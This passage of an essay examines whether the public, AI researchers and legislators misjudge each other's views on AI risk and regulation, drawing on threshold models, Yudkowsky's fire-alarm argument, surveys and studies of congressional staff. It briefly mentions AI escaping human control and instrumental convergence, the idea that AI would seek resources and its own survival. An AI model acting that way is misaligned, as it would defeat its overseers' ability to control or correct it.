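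If people falsify their views on AI, they will give different answers in public and in private. On self-expression in general, the Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* reports that three to four times as many Americans said they did not feel free to express themselves as in the McCarthy era. But people who feel unfree may keep quiet rather than falsify their views.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978) shows how much a group's behavior can depend on a few people. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people at a meeting all want AI licensed, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 speaks up unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then speaks, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

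If the person with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more timid and now has a threshold of 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of speakers falls from 100 to one.

A visitor would conclude that the first meeting was unanimous and that hardly anyone at the second cared about licensing, although all 200 people wanted the same thing. The example is fragile by design, because each step depends on a single person. With 1,000 people, ten at each threshold, one person's extra caution would change nothing. But if all ten people with threshold 0 became a little more cautious, nobody would speak. So silence is weak evidence about private opinion. A sudden outcry is also weak evidence that many people have changed their minds.

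### Strict and loose societies

In Kuran's and Granovetter's models, private views stay fixed. Gavrilets and colleagues built a model in which views, behaviour and beliefs about others all change. They used it to compare "tight" societies, which have strict norms and punish deviation, with "loose" ones, which tolerate it.

Each person has three variables:

- an action, *x*, which is 1 for publicly supporting a new norm, −1 for supporting the old one and 0 for silence
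- a private attitude, *y*, anywhere from −1 to 1
- a belief about the average attitude of others, *ỹ*, on the same scale

People choose the action with the highest value of

*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm, and *c* is the cost of saying anything at all. The weight *k*₁ is how much people care about being true to themselves, and *k*₂ is how much they care about fitting in. Silence has a value of zero.

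Take someone who moderately favours AI licensing (*y* = 0.5) but thinks others strongly oppose it (*ỹ* = −0.8), with no benefit and a cost of 0.2. With invented weights, the same person can do three different things:

| Society | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | Value of honest support | Value of false opposition | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.44 | Speaks honestly |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.05 | Stays silent |
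| Tight | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.74 | 0.34 | Pretends to oppose it |

After people act, their attitudes shift toward what they did, what they saw others do and the beneficial norm. Their beliefs about others shift toward their own attitudes (projection) and toward the behaviour they observed.

In simulations of 10,000 people, the main result was that members of a society can misjudge each other's attitudes even when everyone speaks honestly. Attitudes begin to change before much new behaviour is visible, so beliefs about others' attitudes fall behind. The resulting gap is large and brief in loose societies, and smaller but longer-lasting in tight ones. It eventually disappears in both, provided everyone can observe everyone else.

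Perceptions of public opinion on AI could plausibly lag in this way because opinion has changed quickly, especially among Democrats. People whose impression of Democrats dates from 2021 would now greatly underestimate how many are worried about AI.

The model has considerable limits. Gavrilets and colleagues used no data and chose on theoretical grounds how tightness affects each weight. They deliberately left out unrepresentative friends and distorted news. When they added social networks, local misperceptions could last indefinitely. They also can't say how long a simulation step takes. They estimate that 500 steps would be 50 to 100 days for recycling but could be 10 to 40 years for exposure to news about abortion.

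This makes the model hard to refute. Gavrilets and colleagues cite a study of 55 countries in which people in countries with looser social norms misjudged climate attitudes more, and suggest that these countries were surveyed when misjudgment was near its peak. If countries with tighter norms had misjudged more, one could say that misjudgment in the looser countries had already peaked.

### Telling the causes apart

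A single survey could separate several of these explanations by asking people their own view on AI regulation, how many of the people they know share it, and how many people in the country do. If people project their own views onto others, supporters will estimate higher national support for regulation than opponents do, even when both report the same level of support among people they know. If people instead generalize from those they know, that difference will mostly disappear in the same comparison.

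In a representative sample, people's descriptions of their social circles should average out to roughly the national figure. If they do, and people still guess too low for the country, the error comes from a source other than their acquaintances, such as the news. If the descriptions are already too low, people are misreading their own friends, and silence or pretence is the more likely cause. On some subjects, people describe their circles accurately enough for this comparison to be useful. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin, in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends*, report that asking people about their social circles predicts elections better than asking them how they will vote.

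A survey could test for imperfect memory by asking half the sample how many people support regulation and the other half how many oppose it. If people forget some members of whichever group the question names, the first half will underestimate support and the second half will underestimate opposition. Someone who has absorbed a false picture from the news should underestimate support whichever question they are asked.

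To find out whether people misrepresent their views on AI or just don't voice them, researchers could ask some people for their views anonymously and others in front of colleagues. If people are misrepresenting their views, the two groups' answers should differ. If the answers match, researchers could ask people why they rarely talk about AI and why they think others rarely do. Someone who says "it never comes up" about themselves but "they don't care" about others is treating other people's silence as evidence of their views.

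Researchers would need an experiment to measure how online comments and news influence beliefs about public opinion, because people who read a lot about AI differ from those who don't in too many other ways. They could show randomly assigned groups the same article with mostly supportive, mostly hostile or evenly divided comments, and then ask participants how many people in the country they think support AI regulation.

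Only repeated surveys can distinguish a spiral of silence from a lag in perception. In a spiral, people who think their view is losing ground speak less from one survey to the next, which makes their view seem even less common. In a lag, the gap between perceived and actual opinion widens while opinion is changing fast, then closes by itself without anyone becoming quieter.

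## What AI researchers say in public and assume about each other

If AI researchers hide their worries because their colleagues seem calm, they are more worried as a group than they appear, and they may not realise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggested something like this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

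### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. By his account, five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

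The groups of three need a different baseline from the lone students. If three people each have a 75% chance of responding and ignore each other, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Only three of the eight groups (38%) did. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would almost never produce a result that far below 98%.

Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees people who look calm. A fire alarm solves the problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it together, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky concludes that embarrassment, more than doubt about the fire, keeps people in their seats, because if doubt were the reason, they should hesitate more at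 an alarm than at smoke.

A commenter on the essay offers a simpler explanation, that people obey alarms because schools drill them to. Each student may also have left it to the others to report the smoke, which would explain their inaction even if none of them misjudged what the others thought.

Newer research casts doubt on the general belief that bystanders do nothing. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a cross-national study of video recordings in which people usually intervened in real public conflicts, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. But a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke of unknown origin, so the smoke result could still be right. The experimenters told the actors to look indifferent, so the 10% figure shows how people respond to calm companions but not how often real companions stay calm.

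### From a room to a research field

Yudkowsky applies the experiment to people who think it is too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He thinks they are waiting for an event that will make it clear to everyone at once that AGI is near, and that no such event will come. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that people who wait will, at best, act when it is "too late to help much".

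He also borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. This argument for starting early doesn't depend on the smoke experiment, and would be just as good if every researcher knew what the others thought.

The claim about hidden worry does depend on it, and a research field differs from the room in important ways. Researchers have years to read each other's papers and run surveys, while the students had a few minutes and could observe little except each other's faces. All the students could see the smoke, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether there are any signs of danger. When a well-informed colleague isn't worried, that can be a good reason to worry less.

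The students who were alone matter most to the argument because they show what people do when nobody else is there to influence them. Without them, one could conclude that students don't mind smoke. The nearest equivalent for AI researchers is what they say in surveys, where no colleague is listening. The comparison holds only if many researchers are privately worried, believe that most of their colleagues are not, and keep quiet for that reason.

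### Accounts of self-censorship

People who worry about AI risk often say that researchers avoid the subject. They say that talk of AGI sounds like science fiction and that colleagues may hear it as an attack on their work, so a researcher who becomes worried rarely tells anyone. Some have found that raising the subject was a faux pas, even over lunch.

Social pressure may lead people to exaggerate their worry about AI risk as well as hide it, depending on who is asking. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader was surprised by how high the risk estimates were, and suspected that worried people were overrepresented or that respondents had raised their numbers. Respondents may have known that the survey's organiser, who worked at MIRI, thought the risk was high, and this could have influenced their answers.

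The accounts of silence are good evidence that some researchers censor themselves, but a poor guide to how many do, because most come from people who are already worried and have noticed a silence. Researchers who have never given AI catastrophe much thought are unlikely to write about not mentioning it.

Some worried people think they should speak more bluntly to widen the Overton window, the range of opinions that others consider respectable. Others prefer mild statements that they hope the public will accept. Both groups are guessing what their listeners already think, and the mild speakers risk making their fears look less common than they are. If someone who fears human extinction talks only about misinformation, listeners who share that fear will see one more colleague who doesn't seem worried about extinction.

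### What researchers guess about their colleagues

At least one survey has tested whether AI researchers misjudge each other's views on catastrophe, and it found that on average they did not. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. In May and June 2022, 327 researchers who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues said whether they agreed with a series of statements. They then guessed what share of such researchers would agree, choosing from five bands such as 20–40%.

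The table compares their answers with their guesses. The last column shows what the average guess would be if the pull toward 50% were the only source of error, with the log-odds halved as before.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess | Perception gap (points) | Guess with log-odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% | +1 | 43% |
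| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 | 54% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% | 57% | −16 | 62% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% | −6 | 45% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 | 31% |

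About 36% of researchers were worried, and their colleagues' average guess was 37%. If the worried researchers had been hiding their concern, the average guess should have been well below 36%. Researchers did underestimate the share of colleagues who expected enormous social change, by 16 points, but the tendency to guess closer to 50% could account for 11 of those points. That tendency can't explain the guess about regulation, which was further from 50% than the true figure, but the gap between the two is about the size of the sampling error.

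The accuracy on catastrophe could still be partly luck. If people do halve the log-odds, an average guess of 37% would reflect an impression that only about 26% of colleagues agreed. Individual guesses were also much less accurate than the average. On regulation, 31% of respondents guessed that at most a fifth of the field was in favour, when the true share was about twice that. According to the longer 2022 version of the paper, the 5% who felt "completely confident" about their guesses had the largest average error of any group, at 21 points.

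Researchers can also be very wrong about each other's views. Their largest error concerned scaling, the idea that more data and computing power will be enough. They thought nearly half the field believed this, when only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling at the time did not reflect most of the field's views. Outspoken people therefore probably did distort researchers' picture of their own field, though on this subject those people were optimists about the technology.

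The survey has several weaknesses as a test of the fire alarm argument. It reached about 5% of the researchers it was meant to represent, and over a third of respondents had heard about it on Twitter, where colleagues argue in public. It also predates ChatGPT. Some respondents found "all-out nuclear war" too strong a comparison, and others were thinking of a software failure that launches weapons rather than an AI system that escapes human control.

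Outsiders may have misjudged the field more than its members did. When one of the survey's organisers posted the results online in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a reader replied that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic. This is only one reader's reaction, and nobody seems to have asked a representative group of outsiders what they expected.

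Researchers were split over AGI, and their accurate guesses show that they knew about the split. Michael and colleagues point out that after the survey, "we can know that we know" about it. A well-publicised survey could therefore do part of what a fire alarm does, at least among researchers who read it and expect their colleagues to have read it too.

### Communities that overestimate alarm

Some of the errors are reversed among people closest to the subject. In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most of them did not expect AGI within five years but believed that their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would see safety research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible,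 and they underestimated colleagues' optimism about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. They were much better at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Asked how promising various causes were, they rated AI and other existential risks 3.84 out of 5 on average, but guessed that the others would give an average of 4.43. Guessing toward the middle of the scale would have lowered that second figure, so it can't explain the overestimate. The company suggests that members may have mistaken the priorities of the movement's major funders for those of the whole movement.

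These results are examples of pluralistic ignorance, although AE Studio calls them false consensus. The respondents were volunteers from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two online forums that discuss AI danger at length. People who read those forums may think everyone expects AGI very soon, while people at an ordinary computer science department may get the opposite impression.

Even people who follow the alignment community closely disagree about what it thinks. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that many people its organisers spoke to had "very different intuitions" about where the community stands, so some of them must be wrong.

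### How many AI researchers are worried?

Whether someone misjudges how many researchers are worried about AI depends on what counts as worry, just as the number of people who think AI is conscious depends on the cutoff for counting them. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. In its third survey, in 2023, half the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

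The newest large survey gives a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and job losses were more common answers.

| Survey | Sample | What counts as worry | Share |
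|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 answers, 2024 | Naming existential risk as one's greatest worry | 3% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 researchers, 2024 | Thinking AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% |
| Michael and colleagues | 327 NLP researchers, 2022 | Finding a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible | 36% |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 researchers, 2023 | Giving extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of at least 5% | About 50% |
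| Field | 111 experts, published 2025 | Agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

These figures are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening, and may still expect AI to do more good than harm. A guess that a third of AI researchers are worried could be ten times the true figure or less than half of it, depending on which row it is compared with.

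The 3% also leaves out related fears. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary of the same survey, notes that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. O'Donovan and colleagues put 4% of answers in that category, and smaller shares under advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. These categories and existential risk together cover at most 12% of answers, because one answer could fall into several.

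Who agrees to take part can also affect the results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its third survey. He read the questions and declined, telling Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect an AI catastrophe. If others refused for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism of its wording, but their own question has the opposite problem, because it lets researchers choose only one greatest worry and doesn't measure how seriously they take the others.

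Surveys of AI safety leaders are even more selective. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become safety leaders, and that those who study present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend the same events. Anyone who judged AI researchers by this group would greatly overestimate how alarmed researchers are.

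### Disagreement and uncertainty

Many researchers who say little about catastrophe may not expect one, though others may be concealing their views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps. Roughly, one sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that they may not be able to control. While 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

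The safety researchers in the sample strongly rejected those last two statements, with average ratings below 2 on a five-point scale. The academics and engineers averaged close to the midpoint of 3. If they had merely been hiding the same worries, their survey answers should have been closer to those of the safety researchers.

Some of the experts also held views that sound contradictory. Since 77% and 42% add up to more than 100%, at least 19% must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI was too distant to worry about. A colleague who heard only one of these opinions could easily misjudge that expert's overall position on AI risk.

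Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. This idea is one of the main reasons safety researchers expect advanced AI to be hard to control. A researcher who has never heard the argument isn't concealing a belief in its conclusion. But people who complain that researchers stay silent could still be partly right, because an idea that researchers are reluctant to discuss will also spread slowly.

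Other researchers may be too unsure to have an opinion. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* expresses doubt that most machine learning researchers really assign a probability to an AI catastrophe, even if they give a number in surveys. On this view, they set the possibility aside because they see too little evidence for it, as they would with any speculative claim in their work.

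The early AI Impacts results support this to some extent. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay discuss two questions about when machines would be able to do all human work. The typical answer was 44 years with one wording and 121 with the other. One commenter thinks the second group gave later dates because they had first answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult jobs. An opinion that can shift by 77 years is hard for a colleague to guess, and researchers who know how unsure they are have an honest reason not to announce a date.

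O'Donovan and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. These scientists can sincerely praise AI in a press release and worry about it in private, so a journalist who hears only the praise or only the worry may think them unconcerned or pessimistic.

### What a better survey would have to show

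O'Donovan and colleagues believe that a few powerful voices make AI researchers look more preoccupied with extreme threats than they are. Those who complain of self-censorship believe that researchers look calmer than they are. Each explanation predicts a different combination of private opinions, conversation and guesses:

| Explanation | Answers in private | What researchers tell colleagues | Guesses about colleagues' worry |
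|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worry | Many are worried | Few mention it | Too low |
| Open disagreement | Divided | Divided in the same way | About right |
| Uncertainty | Many have no firm view | They avoid predictions | Scattered, with little confidence |
| Loud minority | Few are worried | The worried talk the most | Too high |

The results of the 2022 NLP survey best fit open disagreement, and AE Studio's look most like a loud minority. Neither survey asked people what they had told their colleagues, so a new one would need to. It could ask researchers anonymously whether they give AI catastrophe at least a 5% chance, with "I have no estimate" as an option. It could then ask whether they have told a colleague their answer in the past year, and how many of 100 researchers in their field they think would give the same answer anonymously.

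The survey would support the fire alarm argument only if it found that many worried researchers had told nobody and that researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried. If 60% were worried, the tendency to guess close to 50% could by itself lower the average guess to about 55%, so an average of 52% would be weak evidence and an average of 30% would be strong evidence. The worried researchers who made the lowest guesses should also be the least likely to have spoken about their worry. If they had spoken as often as the other worried researchers, beliefs about colleagues would probably not explain why researchers stay quiet.

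No published survey appears to have asked the public what share of AI researchers fear a catastrophe. The public seems to think researchers expect conscious AI sooner than they do, but someone can expect conscious AI soon without fearing it. Pollsters could ask people how many of 100 researchers who publish at the main AI conferences would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, and ask a sample of those researchers the same question. They would need to specify the group, because people may otherwise picture company heads or well-known campaigners.

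## How legislators and their staff read public opinion

A majority of voters can want an AI law and not get one because their representatives don't know they want it. This error could arise when some constituents contact the legislator's office, when staff judge what the district thinks, or when the legislator forms a belief about what voters want. The legislator then weighs that belief against other reasons for voting one way or the other. Political scientists have studied this process closely for issues such as guns and climate change, but much less for AI.

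Legislators who misjudge voters are mostly wrong about a group other than their own, so their error isn't pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. But researchers can still measure the perception gap in the usual way.

### Inside a congressional office

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) draws on an August 2016 survey of 101 senior aides from 91 offices and later interviews with 18 of them. The interviewees said offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, which can show how many people favour or oppose a bill. Staff often use these counts when they recommend how the member should vote. They also review the issues constituents have raised most at weekly meetings.

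The counts are a poor guide to the opinions of constituents who never get in touch. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues therefore asked the aides what percentage of people in their member's state or district would agree with each of five policies, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Ninety-one percent of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide.

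Expecting a close election didn't seem to make aides more accurate. Republican aides who expected their member to win by only two points still underestimated support for background checks by about 43 points. Aides with long experience in Congress did no better than newcomers.

The aides' own opinions mattered more. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. On all five policies, aides who agreed with the policy gave higher estimates of public support, relative to the true figure, than those who disagreed. The difference ranged from 17 points for infrastructure spending to 36 for background checks.

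All 18 interviewees said they had understood the question to be about everyone in the district or state, not just the member's supporters. On carbon dioxide, the aides' guesses also didn't closely follow the views of voters in the member's own party.

### Whose letters count

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also tested how aides interpret mail by asking each aide to imagine that the office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. The letters came from employees of a large local company, members of a nonprofit citizens' group, or people described only as constituents. Of the aides who read about employees, 62% thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% of those who read about ordinary constituents and 29% of those who read about the citizens' group.

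Aides have good reason to doubt that letters are representative, because people who write to Congress are unusual. It is harder to see why they should trust employees' letters more than others, since employees of one company share an interest in its success and large companies increasingly organise their workers to write to Congress. If the result holds for AI, a company could make its position look popular by getting its staff to write. But each group had only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

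Outside the experiment, aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups made larger errors. So did aides whose members received a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned. This doesn't show that business contacts cause the errors, because the business groups in the study mostly took conservative positions and the membership groups took liberal ones. On four of the five policies, the liberal position had majority support in virtually every district. An aide who heard mainly from liberal groups would tend to give higher estimates of support for that position, and so be more accurate, even without knowing the district any better.

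The evidence on campaign money is weaker still. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The second half's average was 0.45 higher, which implies that 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a contributor, but with so few aides the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. An aide can also gain a new perspective on a policy without being mistaken about voters.

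### What state politicians guessed

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) is the largest study of politicians' guesses about public opinion. Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 survey responses on nine issues from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. About a fifth of the candidates invited in 2014 took part. Respondents estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with each of several policies, and the researchers compared these estimates with a national survey of 56,200 people.

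The table shows the 2014 results. The last column gives the average guess that a pull toward 50% alone would produce, calculated by halving the log-odds as in earlier sections.

| Policy | True support in the average district | Politicians' average guess | Guess with log-odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | 70% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | 54% |
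| Legal same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | 53% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | 48% |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | 44% |

Politicians underestimated support for all five liberal policies and overestimated support for both conservative ones. The tendency to guess too close to 50% explains the error about birth control, but only 14 of the 36 points of error on background checks. It can't explain the error about legal status for immigrants, because that guess was further from 50% than actual support was. This makes the study better evidence of a conservative bias than the survey of congressional aides, in which most of the policies were liberal and popular, so both kinds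 of error would usually lead aides to underestimate support.

Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. They underestimated support for same-sex marriage by 15 points, compared with 2 for Democrats. In districts evenly split on the issue, the average Republican thought opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one. Both parties underestimated support for background checks, Republicans by 42 points and Democrats by 32. False consensus may have contributed to the Republicans' errors, but it should have led Democrats to overestimate support for liberal policies, and in 2014 they underestimated support for all five.

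Broockman and Skovron consider whether politicians might know something that polls miss. The results were similar when the politicians' guesses were compared with the views of people who had voted, and when the analysis included only incumbents or only closely contested districts. In the few districts where both candidates answered, Republicans still generally rated the district as more conservative than their opponents did, so the two candidates couldn't both be right. Broockman and Skovron also cite evidence that Republican candidates lose votes by taking more extreme positions, which would be surprising if these candidates understood their voters better than pollsters did.

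### Who gets in touch

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians overestimate how conservative their constituents are partly because they hear more from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republicans made up 50% of people in congressional districts with a Republican representative, but 62% of those who said they had contacted the representative. In districts with a Democratic representative, the figures were 36% and 40%.

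This fits the larger errors among Republican politicians but is too small to explain them. Suppose every Republican opposed a policy and everyone else supported it. A Republican representative who treated the people who contacted the office as a fair sample would estimate support at 38% when it was 50%, an error of 12 points. Republican politicians' error on background checks was more than three times as large.

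People who care intensely about an issue may distort legislators' view of public opinion more than party does. Broockman and Skovron report that 46% of gun owners who belong to the National Rifle Association have contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 12% of people who don't own guns. They treat direct contact as one sign of a wider imbalance that also appears in town hall meetings and organised campaigns.

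Hearing from more Republicans than Democrats should hardly distort a legislator's view of public opinion on AI by itself. In the spring 2026 Annenberg survey, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At those rates, 65% of people in a district split evenly between the two parties would hold this view. A representative who heard from 62 Republicans for every 38 Democrats would guess 62%. A serious error would need another cause, such as industry campaigns or a small group of people with strong feelings about AI.

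### How general is the conservative bias?

Research on climate change suggests that knowledgeable people misjudge public opinion in some of the same ways as everyone else. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, analysed six surveys of the American and Chinese publics, congressional aides and scholars of international relations. Americans underestimated how many of their compatriots thought global warming was happening, whether or not they thought so themselves. Congressional aides underestimated national support for regulating carbon dioxide, whatever their own view. The aides' answers came from the same August 2016 survey that Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used, so they do not independently confirm that study.

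Some of the public's errors were modest. In 2015, 64% of Americans expected the United States to keep its side of a climate agreement with China. Those who expected this guessed that 59% of Americans agreed with them, and those who didn't guessed 40%. The average guess was therefore about 52%, 12 points too low, and a pull toward the middle could account for 7 of those points. Expertise evidently didn't prevent false consensus, since among the 1,054 international relations scholars, those who expected the United States to comply also gave higher estimates of how many Americans expected it.

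In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Matt Grossmann notes that a later study gives less support to earlier findings of an overall conservative bias. One of the study's researchers, whom he interviews, describes a large and persistent false consensus effect in which "elites believe the public believes what they do".

Each result could be right for its own time and group. Broockman and Skovron didn't expect the bias to be permanent. They found no similar pattern in surveys of politicians and other elites from 1958, 1992 and 2000, although those surveys have serious limitations. Republicans and Democrats also contacted politicians at similar rates in the 1980s and early 1990s. If unequal contact contributes to the bias, the bias could shrink or reverse when liberals become more active.

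It's unclear what a conservative bias would mean for AI. A legislator who thinks of AI rules as business regulation might assume that conservative voters oppose them, while one who thinks of them as a check on Silicon Valley might assume that conservative voters support them. The size of the error also matters. 68% of Americans want more AI regulation. An error as large as the one on same-sex marriage would produce a guess of 61%, still a clear majority, but an error as large as the one on background checks would produce a guess of 32%.

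### What officials themselves think about AI

People's guesses about others' opinions tend to reflect their own, so officials' views on AI may indicate how they read the public's. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

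Across both surveys, 52% of these officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report a survey of state legislators from December 2021 to early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices responded, so the results are only a rough guide. Of the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry.

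Neither survey asked officials what their constituents thought, so neither can show a perception gap. Congressional aides who favoured limits on carbon dioxide underestimated how many Americans agreed with them, so officials who want AI regulation could make the same mistake. False consensus alone would probably not lead these officials to guess that most voters opposed regulation.

### Whom officials hear from on AI

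When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whom they should listen to about AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Republicans also gave more weight to members of the public, while Democrats gave more to academics and the federal government.

Two hearings in Colorado show that legislators can learn a good deal from witnesses about the arguments over a bill, but little about how many voters agree with each side. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing or asked for major changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. At a hearing the following year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition.

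Governments that invite everyone to comment on AI policy don't hear from many ordinary citizens either. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) summarises research by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on consultations in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, most of them from academics, companies and policy insiders. The American consultation contained 52 highly technical sub-questions, and Colombia published its draft plan only two days before its consultation.

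Self-selection is a bigger problem here than the small number of respondents. A random sample of 326 Americans would be enough to estimate support for a policy to within about five or six points. But people who choose to answer dozens of technical questions are far from a random sample, and adding a million more like them would not remove the bias. An official who wants to know what the public thinks would learn more from a small random poll.

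The submissions also seem to have had little influence. Moreno and Aaronson found no clear changes in American or Colombian policy as a result, and only limited adjustments in Australia. Officials may have discounted the submissions as unrepresentative or paid them little attention for other reasons.

### The 99–1 vote

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill, shortly before passing the bill. The moratorium would have favored AI companies over the states, and states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Pollsters writing about the vote in the Cobb County Courier had found three months earlier that most Americans, including most Republicans, wanted strict regulation of AI.

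The vote suggests that senators didn't think the public strongly opposed AI rules, since more of them would probably have defended the moratorium if they had. But it doesn't show that they knew how popular regulation was, because they had other reasons to oppose the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors had publicly opposed it, as had state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. A senator could defer to them, or object to Congress restricting the states, without having any view of what voters thought about AI.

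The margin probably also exaggerates how much senators agreed. Once a provision is certain to lose, its remaining supporters gain little by voting for it, so some may join the majority, much as people in Granovetter's threshold model join in when enough others have acted. Senators can also agree to keep the states free to regulate AI much more easily than they can agree on a federal law, which would require them to decide what the rules should be.

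The dispute has continued, with a second failed attempt in Congress and President Trump's push for a lenient national policy. Republican leaders who support that policy aren't necessarily misjudging voters. They could know that most Americans want AI regulation and still think that fifty different sets of state rules would do more harm than good.

### Other reasons for inaction

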